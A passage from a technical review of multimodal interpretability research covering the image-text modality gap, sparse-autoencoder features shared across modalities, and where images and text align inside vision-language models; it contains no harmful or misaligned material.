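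Yaras and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch using several methods to keep the temperature higher, including fixing it at values between 0.04 and 0.1. They found that smaller gaps between image and text embeddings went with better retrieval. Zero-shot classification depended much more on how evenly the embeddings were spread than on the size of the gap.

Another remedy is to constrain the embedding space itself. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) passed the outputs of frozen encoders through a small shared adapter and a softmax, so that each embedding became a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Rotating such a list generally breaks these constraints, so embeddings from different modalities have less freedom to occupy separate regions.

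The distance between the modalities' means fell by 97 to 99%, but part of this drop occurred because distances are smaller in the new space. Relative to the spread within each modality, the gap fell from 0.73 to 0.48 for one adapter on the COCO image dataset, but rose from 0.28 to 0.32 for another on the Flickr30k dataset. Audio-text retrieval stayed about the same or improved slightly in most comparisons, while image-text retrieval became slightly worse.

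### Why the same change helps one task and harms another

Researchers can also reduce the gap after training by changing the embeddings. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings by different amounts and found that a larger gap was best on three classification datasets and a smaller gap on two others. The improvements were at most about two percentage points. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the researchers reported the best shift for each dataset.

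In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) explain why such results disagree. They found that a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and text embeddings across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. They then compared four ways of removing the gap on three tasks: zero-shot classification, standard retrieval of texts for an image or images for a text, and mixed retrieval, where images and texts are ranked together in one list. The table shows the average changes. NDCG, the score for mixed retrieval, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items rank near the top.

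| Change to the embeddings | Classification accuracy | Standard retrieval (recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean offset along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.13 |
| Delete each embedding's coordinate in that direction | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.14 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.12 |
| Subtract each modality's whole mean, then rescale | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.17 |

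Classification compares one image $x$ with several class names $t_c$. If we subtract a vector $c$ from the image, each score changes by $-c \cdot t_c$. These changes cancel when we compare classes only if $c$ is perpendicular to the differences among the class names. The gap direction did not quite meet that condition. Subtracting the offset changed 27% of predictions, making 7.8% of all answers newly wrong and 5.8% newly right.

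Rescaling is the main reason standard retrieval gets worse after the deletion. The deletion leaves the candidates with different lengths, and dividing each one by its own length distorts their ranking. Average recall fell from 85.1% to 70.7%. A correction calculated from the geometry of the embeddings raised it to 84.4%, which supports this explanation.

In mixed retrieval, the gap itself causes the problem. The original models ranked candidates from the query's own modality first, just as Spider-Man's photograph in the toy example is closer to the horse's photograph than to his own name. This test was an extreme case, because the relevant item was always in the other modality. Deleting the gap coordinate raised the score from 0.0002 to 0.22. In a more varied test, with text queries and documents that could contain images, text or both, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.66. The same kind of offset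 can also push the output of a probe trained on one modality across its threshold.

Image and text embeddings are also arranged differently, and no constant shift can remove that part of the gap. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted the mean from each set, the distributions of images and texts still differed in 21 of the 23 combinations. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the classes nearest to each class, once by image embeddings and once by text embeddings. On most datasets, about half of all pairs of classes appeared in opposite orders in the two rankings, as we would expect if the rankings were unrelated.

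### Robustness to small changes

Chowers and colleagues argue that a gap between image and text embeddings makes models less robust, even when it does not reduce their accuracy. They define robustness as the probability that adding noise to the embeddings does not change an item's nearest neighbour in the other modality.

Suppose a model decides whether an image shows Spider-Man or a horse by choosing the name whose embedding is nearer to the image's. The boundary between the two answers passes through the midpoint between the name embeddings. If noise moves these embeddings and tilts the boundary by 5 degrees, the boundary shifts by 0.14 at a distance of 1.6 from the midpoint and by 0.035 at a distance of 0.4. An image far from the names is therefore more likely to fall on the wrong side.

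They move the texts towards the images along the gap direction, after removing any part of that direction in which the texts vary. They prove that, without noise, this leaves every image's nearest text unchanged. Sharma and Saxena's subtraction did not remove the part in which the texts vary, which explains why, unlike this method, it does not preserve accuracy.

In tests on several models, closing the gap in this way made predictions more stable under random noise and when the researchers stored the embeddings with fewer digits. Accuracy without noise stayed the same. The method also improved accuracy on a visual question-answering test when the researchers reworded the answers. Rewording mostly moves embeddings within the text region, which violates the proof's assumptions about noise, so this result is evidence that the benefit extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

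Widening the gap can reduce some harmful errors, however. Liang and colleagues tested how often CLIP's top label for a photograph of a face was a crime-related or non-human term. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 lowered the rate for all seven racial groups, for example from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces, with almost no loss of accuracy. Making the gap too small increased the crime-related labels, and making it too large increased the non-human ones.

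## How many features in a joint embedding space serve both modalities?

The average image embedding differs from the average text embedding, but images and text may still share features for individual concepts. For example, every image embedding might be shifted by the same constant offset, while the feature for baseball is the same in photographs and captions. To find out, researchers train SAEs on image and text embeddings together and check which inputs activate each feature.

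### Counting features by what activates them

Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, all of which place images and text in a joint space. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, the dataset of captioned photographs, and gave each feature $i$ a modality score:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_i)}$$

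The two expectations are the feature's average activation over images and over captions. A feature that only images activate scores 1, one that only text activates scores 0, and one that both activate equally scores 0.5.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. When the researchers weighted each feature by its average activation (its energy), almost none of the weight was in the middle. The features that contribute most to rebuilding the embeddings are therefore nearly all specific to one modality, a pattern called the modality split.

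The split recurs across training runs. The 512 most used features are the most one-sided, and their similarity between runs was 0.92. Many of the unstable features were coherent but rare, such as one for yaks. When the researchers varied the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image, the SAE learned different numbers of image and text features, but the heavily used ones kept reappearing. This type of SAE therefore splits features by modality reliably, but these results don't yet show that the model itself does.

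Counting a feature as shared if it fires at least once for an image and at least once for a caption gives much more sharing. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, trained a standard SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP embeddings of COCO and tested it on 10,000 new image-caption pairs. By this count, 5,364 features, or 65%, were shared. Another 2,118 fired only for images, 652 fired only for captions, and 58 never fired.

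The two results are compatible. A feature that fires for 1,000 photographs and, just as strongly, for one caption counts as shared under the second method, even though its modality score is 0.999. The proportion of shared features also depends on the model. Among features that fired at all, it was 66% in CLIP, 46% in SigLIP2 and 82% in AIMv2, although the last two figures come from a different set of captioned images. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) also classes most features in CLIP-type models as cross-modal, with an overall lean towards images.

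A feature that fires for both images and text can represent a different concept in each. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied a generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and had language models describe what activates each SAE feature in images and in text. Of the features that both modalities activated, only 29 to 33% had matching descriptions, depending on the layer.

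### Neutral directions that only one modality activates

A feature that fires only for images might encode "this is an image". To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues projected all the embeddings onto each feature's direction and measured how well the result separated images from text. An accuracy of 100% means the direction encodes modality, and 50% means it is perpendicular to every direction that does. Many of the most used features were close to 100%, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, were close to 50%, even though most features fire almost exclusively for one modality.

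The SAE's cut-off can explain this combination. Suppose the dot product with a "surfing" direction is about 0.30 for photographs of surfing, 0.25 for captions about surfing, and 0 for everything else. Nearly all inputs score 0, so the direction is a poor guide to modality. But if the SAE discards values below 0.28, the feature fires only for photographs. (In these SAEs, the cut-off varies with how strongly other features respond.) Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect, and it means the SAE itself produces at least part of the split.

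They also treat the neutral directions as evidence of cross-modal meaning, which is a weaker inference. For example, the position of Spider-Man's arms varies among images but not among captions. If the captions all fall in the middle of the images' range, the direction for arm position will also poorly distinguish images from captions, even though it represents nothing in text.

If a concept has one feature for images and another for text, the two may still work as a pair. The bridge score measures this for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$:

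$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left(z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average runs over matching image-caption pairs, and $d_i \cdot d_j$ is the cosine between the two directions. The score is high when the two features are active together and point in similar directions. It often links one feature to several. For example, an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of text features. But the score does not correct for how common the features are, so two features that are active on nearly every input have a high average product whatever they represent.

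### One concept with two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the split reflects a real difference in the embeddings. They trained one SAE on images and another on text, so that neither had to fit both modalities, and then looked for features whose activations correlate across matching images and captions. Unlike the bridge score, correlation corrects for how common a feature is.

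In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42). For "policeman", the cosine distance was 0.50. Across four models, even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 typically had directions that were well apart. Lee and colleagues call this cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

Some of that distance must be noise, because even two SAEs trained on the same images would not find identical directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues' runs had a similarity of 0.92, which suggests noise of about 0.08 for heavily used features, far below 0.42. For rare features, noise could account for the whole distance. Retraining the image SAE with a new seed and measuring how far its baseball direction moves would give a proper baseline.

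Different directions could still be related in a regular way, for instance by a single rotation. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) rely on something like this in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, where they apply one learned rotation to the text embeddings of concepts and use the results to approximate image embeddings.

### Why an SAE stores both directions

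Lee and colleagues model a matching image $x$ and caption $y$ as containing the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$, but along different directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \psi_i$$

With $n$ concepts, there are $2n$ directions to store. If each concept is so rare that an input almost never contains more than one, the SAE usually has to rebuild only a single direction. With $m \geq 2n$ features, it can give each direction its own feature, and the only remaining error comes from the rare inputs with several concepts.

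The best single feature for both baseball directions lies halfway between them and loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, where $\rho$ is their cosine. This loss is 21% for baseball. Accurate reconstruction therefore requires two features, even though both represent baseball.

Making the SAE smaller does not fix the split between image and text features. With fewer than $2n$ features, some directions have to share one, and the best grouping (when all concepts are equally strong) tends to combine directions that are close, whatever they mean. Suppose the image directions for baseball and softball had a cosine of 0.8. Merging them would lose only 10% of each, so a small SAE would merge pictures of the two sports before it merged pictures of baseball with the word "baseball". Some features may also never fire, which leaves the SAE with fewer usable features than its size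 suggests.

The theory assumes an encoder that activates only the single best feature for each input, so it cannot represent a photograph as "image" plus "baseball". It also assumes that the embeddings have no constant offset and that captions are complete. Under these assumptions, Lee and colleagues prove that any gap between matching embeddings means that at least one concept has two directions. In real embeddings, an offset or a caption that omits something in the photograph, such as rain, could produce a gap even if every concept had only one direction.

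### Separating the modality from the concept

In the earlier example of a gap, Spider-Man's photograph was at (0.6, 0.8) and his name was at (0.6, −0.8). The first coordinate distinguishes Spider-Man from the horse, and the second distinguishes images from text. An SAE could store a separate feature for each point, or it could store one feature for "image", one for "text" and one for each concept. With 1,000 concepts, the shared concept features would reduce the total from 2,000 features to 1,002, but each embedding would need two active features instead of one. Training can therefore favor separate image and text features for each concept when the SAE has plenty of features but a tight limit on how many can be active.

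Kaushik and colleagues prove a related result about completely split dictionaries, in which no image shares an active feature with any caption. Given such a dictionary and $n$ matching pairs whose embeddings have positive dot products, there is another dictionary, with $n$ more features, in which each pair shares an active feature. Each embedding needs at most one more active feature.

The proof divides a text direction into a part along an image direction and a perpendicular remainder. With the baseball directions, the text direction becomes 0.58 times the image direction plus 0.81 times a new one, so the image feature fires for both image and text. The embeddings alone therefore don't require features to split completely by modality. But one extra feature per pair would add hundreds of thousands of features for a dataset like COCO, and the construction works for any two directions with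 a positive dot product, even if they don't share a meaning.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the SAE computes its activations. Its matching-pursuit SAE picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. In the example above, it would first pick "image" for the photograph and "text" for the name. Subtracting those directions' contributions would leave (0.6, 0) in both cases, so the photograph and the name would then activate the same Spider-Man feature.

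The modality scores from this SAE on CLIP embeddings of COCO were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle of the range. The other three models gave similar results. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to one modality and leave what the two share. Recording which features the SAE selects at each step would test this.

Training uses no information about which caption belongs to which image, so the shared features that matching pursuit finds do not come from rewarding the SAE for matching captions to images. But a score of 0.5 means only that a feature's average activation is equal for images and text. A feature that fired for pictures of dogs and for texts about tax forms could have the same score, so one still has to compare the images and texts that activate each feature. Matching pursuit is also greedy, taking the best direction at each step,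 which may not give the best combination overall.

### Rewarding matched features

Kaushik and colleagues instead train on matching pairs and add a penalty. If $z$ and $w$ are the SAE activations for an image and its caption, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

The sum is 2 when the image and caption each activate a different feature at strength 1, and 1.41 when they activate the same one. During training, the researchers also mask the same random set of features for the image and its caption, so both must be encoded using the remaining features.

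This group-sparse SAE raised the number of features that fired for both modalities in the COCO test from 5,364 to 6,909. Its activations were also more useful across modalities. When the researchers classified ImageNet photographs by comparing these activations, accuracy was 37.3%, up from 30.3% with a standard SAE but below the 68.6% achieved with the original CLIP embeddings.

This method imposes sharing, because the penalty is lower when both members of a pair use the same feature, even if the directions differ. For a single concept, Lee and colleagues prove that a weak penalty leaves the two directions separate, a stronger one replaces them with a single direction halfway between them, and a very strong one turns every feature off.

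*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler version. The paper assumes that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and text. Its training term is stricter, since it rewards similar activations for each image and its own caption. The feature for dogs and tax forms would satisfy the assumption but earn no reward. The paper adds this term to a matching-pursuit SAE with a weight of about 0.0001.

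To test whether the term creates false shared features, they used artificial data with known directions. When shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the term raised the accuracy of the recovered activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the term. At this weight, the term seems to reveal existing shared features rather than create new ones. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with directions at a cosine distance of 0.5 and found that stronger weights improved the match between modalities but recovered the true directions less well.

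Shuffling the captions would be a useful further control for both methods. If training on mismatched pairs produced just as many shared features, the count would reflect the penalty and not the embeddings.

Liao and colleagues' structured SAE applies its penalties only to image patches. The penalties encourage each feature to concentrate on one coherent region and the patches in a region to use the same few features, but they don't reward features for matching text. At layer 10, the share of features with both image and text triggers fell from 77% to 48%. Among those features, the share whose image and text descriptions agreed rose from 33% to 37%. Multiplying these shares shows that features with matching meanings fell from 25% to 18% of all the features that the language models could describe.

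### Removing the one-sided features

Using the alignment term, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that most features in six models fired for both modalities at moderate strength. A few very active features fired for only one modality and behaved much like a constant offset. This contradicts Papadimitriou and colleagues on the number of shared features, but in both studies the strongest features fired for only one modality.

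Dhimoïla and colleagues also measured how much shared features contribute to the similarity between matching pairs, relative to one-sided features. The alignment term raised this ratio in every model, by a factor of 1.6 to 13. But even without the term, shared features contributed more than one-sided ones in four of the six models, so matching pursuit alone had found much of the sharing.

They then deleted all the one-sided features and tested retrieval again. This nearly closed the gap between images and text. By their measure, recall fell by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model and by at most 0.021 in the other five. Without the alignment term, it fell by 0.224 in the smaller CLIP model and by at most 0.039 in the others.

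This is stronger evidence than any count of activations, because it tests which features the model depends on to match images with captions. However, the researchers deleted features from the SAE's reconstructions, which miss 12% to 26% of the variance in the embeddings. Subtracting the same features from the original embeddings would show whether the missing variance affects the result.

### Matching features after training

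Lee and colleagues avoid the compromise between directions by using separate SAEs for images and text. After training, they pair each image feature with one text feature to maximize total correlation, and give both the same number without changing their directions. The table compares the methods on CLIP, using SAE activations to find the right caption for a COCO photograph and to classify ImageNet photographs.

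| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

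The researchers matched the features on a different dataset from the two in the table, so the correspondence between image and text features holds beyond the pairs used to find it. CLIP seems to represent many concepts with corresponding image and text features that do not share a direction. But the method forces a one-to-one pairing, so every active feature gets a partner, even if it has no real counterpart or, like the surfboard feature, has several. The alignment term may have done badly here because these SAEs did not use matching pursuit.

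Lee and colleagues also tested the matches by changing embeddings. For each of 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature most associated with captions that mention it. They then added the direction of the matching image feature to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. The altered embeddings retrieved photographs that did contain the object, more reliably than embeddings altered using the other methods. Adding the text feature's direction to the same photograph embeddings would directly test heterogeneity. If it worked equally well, the angle between the two directions would matter little in practice.

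## Where do images and text meet inside models that generate text?

CLIP processes images and text in separate encoders and compares only their outputs. In an adapter model, the image tokens for a photograph of Spider-Man pass through the same layers as the typed question that follows them. Each token's activation is a running total that every layer adds to. Within a layer, attention copies information from one position to another.

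The activation at an image position may come to resemble the one that the typed name "Spider-Man" would produce. But if the model has already copied the information needed for the answer from the image positions to the question's tokens, the resemblance comes too late to affect the answer. The depth at which images and text align therefore matters as much as whether they align.

### Images in a frozen language model

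In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model trained only on text processes images. They trained only a single linear layer, which connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B. Because the language model did not change, they could use existing SAEs for its text activations. At each layer, they measured how accurately an SAE could reconstruct the image activations and how many features it needed. They also asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three most active features matched the picture.

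All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26, after the share of pictures with a matching feature rose steeply. Much of the matching therefore happened inside the language model, rather than in the linear layer that passes images to it. Schwettmann and colleagues found the same in their study of GPT-J.

This method compares images with text at the same layer, so it may understate how well they match. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports that another study, *LatentLens*, found that image tokens entering a language model already resemble text activations from its later layers. An image encoder has already done a lot of processing by then, while a typed word has had none. An SAE for layer 1 would therefore miss a match between image tokens at that layer and text at, for example, layer 15.

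### What changes when the language model learns from images

Most adapter models also train the language model on images. Researchers at Oxford measured the effect through model diffing, comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from before and after this training. They took an SAE for the original language model and continued training it on activations from the multimodal one. Each feature keeps its index in the dictionary, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions shows how much the direction has changed.

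In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied this to LLaVA-MORE, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs trained further on text positions stayed close to the originals at every layer. Those trained further on image positions differed greatly from the originals in the early layers and resembled them only in deeper layers, much as in the frozen model.

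The larger follow-up, MMDiff, covers three models (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*). In PaliGemma 2, the researchers found that 96.4% of about 426,000 features kept their direction, 3.4% rotated and 0.2% were new. These figures cover only text positions, so they show how the model's processing of a question changes when it also has a picture. Some of the stability is automatic, because nearly half the features never fired on the researchers' image questions, and further training doesn't move a feature that never fires.

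To test whether the changed features matter, the researchers removed one direction at a time from the text positions in every layer. For ten features linked to spatial relations in PaliGemma 2, accuracy on the relevant questions fell by 12 points on average, and by 31 for "right side of". Accuracy on general questions about images fell by at most one point. Removing the same directions from a version of PaliGemma 2 that had not gone through the final stage of training lowered accuracy by only 3 points on average.

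Batra and colleagues conclude that multimodal training largely created this spatial ability. But the earlier version had already learned from images, so the comparison can't show what came from text alone. The ten features also had the largest effects in the later version, which exaggerates the contrast.

A simpler test in the same paper is more informative about sharing. When the researchers kept the question but replaced the picture with a plain grey one, the average activation of the spatial features fell by only 8%, compared with 37% for features involved in reading words in pictures. So the spatial features respond mostly to the typed question, and the image adjusts how strongly they activate. This is a more limited kind of sharing than in a feature that activates for either a photograph or a name.

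### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models place inputs with similar meanings near one another in their middle layers, whatever the language or modality. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from different senses.

Their basic test compares an image $x$ with its own caption $y$ and an unrelated caption $u$. If $h$ is the activation at a given layer, the hypothesis predicts

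$$\text{sim}\big(h(x), h(y)\big) > \text{sim}\big(h(x), h(u)\big)$$

This held on average for 1,000 captioned photographs in two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, and for 1,000 sound clips and their labels in the audio model SALMONN. Unlike CLIP, these models have no training objective that directly rewards such similarity. But the test is easy to pass. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would be enough, even though an image activation with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its caption's activation points in a mostly different direction.

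The researchers also tried to read the middle layers as words. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Applying that matrix to an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, shows which word the activation there is closest to. When the researchers gave LLaVA images of a single colour, the closest word in some middle layers was the colour's name for just over 20% of image patches. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, although most patches were closest to some other word.

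To test whether the model uses this shared space, researchers gave Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with a vector made from words. They made this vector by subtracting the old colour's word vector from the new colour's. When asked which two colours the image contained, the model named the new colour and the untouched one in over 80% of cases when the edit was made at the layer where it worked best. If the edit had only made the new colour's name more likely everywhere, it should have displaced both original colours. However, the vector also makes the old colour's name less likely, so a direct effect on word choice could still produce the right answer.

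The experiment with sounds avoids that problem. The researchers played SALMONN an animal sound and asked whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they subtracted the vector for the animal's name and added the vector for another animal's name. For a barking dog, they might subtract "dog" and add "duck". The model's answers shifted towards "no" when the new animal was not a mammal, and towards "yes" when it was. Later layers must have used the inserted word's meaning, because the word was not an answer to the question.

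### The same pattern across languages

Languages are a clearer example of shared features than images and text are, because all languages enter the model as text tokens and because a translation, unlike a caption, preserves nearly all of the original's content.

Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations and found that the activations for a sentence and its translation were most similar, relative to unrelated sentences, in the middle layers. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its activations from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan 2, which learned mainly from Chinese, the pattern was reversed. The researchers could also make Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese writing more positive by adding the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad". This worked about as well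 as using Spanish or Chinese words.

BLOOM, whose training data was more evenly balanced across languages, also placed translations close together, but its middle layers did not resemble any one language. A shared representation may therefore not decode into readable words, so if a logit lens returns nonsense for an image, that is weak evidence that the image's representation shares nothing with text.

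Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found the same division of labour among individual features when it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. All three languages shared the features for smallness and for opposites, while separate features determined the language of the answer.

### Features that become shared after the model has used the image

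*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on both image and text activations at five layers of LLaVA-Next, from layer 8 to layer 24. Human raters described what activated each of about 250 features and units in images and in text. The two descriptions matched more often in deeper layers.

Yet LLaVA-Next seems to use its image positions mostly before then. When the researchers set all image activations to zero at a layer after the twelfth, the model's descriptions of pictures stayed just as coherent. Coherence is a loose measure, since a fluent description can be wrong, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers subtracted the average activation for one kind of object from the average for another and added the result to the image positions. This changed the model's descriptions. For example, after an edit towards "pizza", it described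 a photograph of hay bales as a picnic. The edits worked best in the early to middle layers and had less effect in deeper ones.

Vectors made from the typed names of the objects, by contrast, worked no better than random ones. This appears to contradict the edits to Chameleon, but the experiments differ. Chameleon was trained on images and text together from the start, and the edit involved four plain colours and replaced the activations at every later layer. In LLaVA-Next, the researchers added a vector at one layer and tried to turn one kind of object into another. The result shows that a direction for "pizza" in text may not work on a picture.

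Shanbhag and colleagues argue that adapter models typically integrate images late, processing the text first, leaving the image almost unchanged, and retrieving it near the end. In PaliGemma 3B, which has 18 layers, they replaced the activations in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. Doing this at the image positions hardly changed the model's predictions (a divergence of 0.20, where 0 means no change), while doing it at the text positions produced a divergence of 34.2.

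They take this as proof that image activations barely change between the early and late layers, but the result is equally consistent with the activations changing a lot. If the last layers no longer read the image positions, replacing the activations there has no effect, however much they have changed. The text positions also include the last one, from which the model computes its next word, so overwriting them would ruin any model's output.

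Comparing neighbouring layers directly gives better evidence. The cosine between an image token's activations in successive layers was high throughout and still about 0.91 near layer 15. But small changes in direction can add up. Seventeen steps with a cosine of 0.95 each, all in new directions, would leave a cosine of only 0.42 between the first layer and the last.

The same study suppressed the attention heads (parallel attention computations within a layer) that draw most on the image. Suppressing 20 heads reduced the share of captions that another model judged accurate from 83% to 66%, but the share of questions answered correctly stayed at 68%. Most of the experiments used only 100 to 200 examples, so it is hard to tell how general this result is.

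### Different components for the same task

Similar activations do not tell us whether the same parts of the network produced them. Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version:

- counting objects
- adding or multiplying two numbers, and similar sums
- naming the colour of an object from its position
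- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging the mood of a scene

To find a circuit, they paired each prompt with one that has a different answer. For each component (an attention head or a feed-forward unit at a particular position), they estimated how far the model's preference for the right answer would fall if the component took the value it has on the other prompt. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserves 80% of the preference.

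They scored the overlap between a text circuit $L$ and an image circuit $V$ by dividing the components in both by the components in either:

$$\frac{|L \cap V|}{|L \cup V|}$$

The overlap score is corrected for chance, so 0% means two circuits overlap no more than random circuits of the same sizes would, and 100% means they are identical. The average score is 18%, but scores differ widely between parts of the prompt.

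| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Effect of swapping this part between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Data (the image, or the text that replaces it) | Near 0 | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| Query (the typed question) | 12% | Little change |
| Answer (the last position) | 38% | Little change |

This scoring method understates the overlap. Two circuits of equal size with an uncorrected score of 18% share 31% of their components. The image circuits were also larger, averaging 15% of the model's components compared with 7% for text, so an average-sized text circuit would score only 47% even if it lay entirely inside an average-sized image circuit. Even so, 12% is surprisingly low for the query, where the model processes the same typed words in both versions.

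Circuits with so few common components can still replace each other because they add to the same running total. Suppose one unit adds the vector (1, 0) when the prompt contains a photograph of Spider-Man, and a different unit adds (1, 0) when it contains his name. The two activations are identical, so later layers process them the same way. The component overlap is zero, yet either unit would have the same effect as the other if it were active. A semantic hub is therefore compatible with separate circuits, because the hub depends on what the running total contains and not on which units wrote it.

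The data positions are the exception because the components there convert raw input into a usable form, and image tokens differ greatly from typed words.

### Sending late activations back to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also matched each image token with the most similar token in the text version of the prompt, and measured the average similarity at each layer. The similarity grew with depth, but became high only after later positions had copied most of the information they use.

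If timing is the problem, making the late activations available earlier should help. The researchers ran the model on an image, saved the image activations from a later layer, then inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used this method, called back-patching, on text questions that require two steps, such as identifying a person and then recalling a fact about them.

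Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The improvement ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging mood. Back-patching also gives the model more computation, because the image passes through some layers twice, and that alone might help. To check this, the researchers did the same with the text versions, which improved less than the image versions in about 79% of cases. They chose the best pair of layers for each task and model, so some of the average gain may be luck.

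### Recognising an entity too late to recall facts about it

Back-patching helped least with factual recall, and *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. When a language model processes Spider-Man's name, its early feed-forward layers retrieve much of the stored information about him at the positions of the name. When the model processes an image of him, it identifies him only after those layers have run, too late for them to retrieve that information.

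Researchers compared 14 multimodal models, where possible with the text-only models they were built on. They counted a question only if the model first identified the entity in the picture. Even so, 11 of the 14 recalled fewer facts from an image than from a typed name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first.

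| Model | Typed name | Image | Typed name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

In the text-only models, the early layers at the name's positions had a large effect on the answer. Images had a similar early effect in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but not in the three LLaVA models tested. Simple classifiers also identified the pictured object from the early layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but did poorly on those of the LLaVA models.

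This last result seems to conflict with *Line of Sight*, where classifiers recognised objects well throughout LLaVA-Next. The studies used different models and test sets, so the information may be present early in some LLaVA models but not others. It may also be present in a form that a classifier can learn to use but the fact-retrieving layers cannot.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the early layers matter. For each LLaVA model, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered wrongly and its text-only counterpart had answered correctly. They copied the text model's early feed-forward outputs for the name into the LLaVA model, at the position where they estimated it would help most. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when the position was random. Back-patching, which moves late image activations to earlier layers, corrected only 13%, so it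 is not always enough. The late activations may encode Spider-Man's identity in a form that the early layers do not process as his name.

A model can also get around the problem by reasoning in writing. Once it has written "Spider-Man", the name is text tokens that pass through every layer from the beginning. When instructed to reason this way, Pixtral 12B, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 all recalled more facts from images than from typed names. LLaVA-MORE improved by five points on both, so the gap between them remained.

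## How do architecture, data and training order change the amount of sharing?

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, unlike the LLaVA models, recognise a pictured person early enough to recall facts about that person. But these models differ in size, data, architecture and order of training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Other researchers have trained sets of models, changing one condition at a time, but most measured loss or accuracy, which can improve without any change in how many features images and text share.

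### Images and text that nobody has matched

*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) trained a network alternately on images and texts, without the image-caption pairs that CLIP depends on. Each modality had its own encoder and decoder, with a shared transformer between them. The decoders reconstructed the input or predicted its next piece. The loss never compared an image with a text, so the shared weights were the only connection between the modalities.

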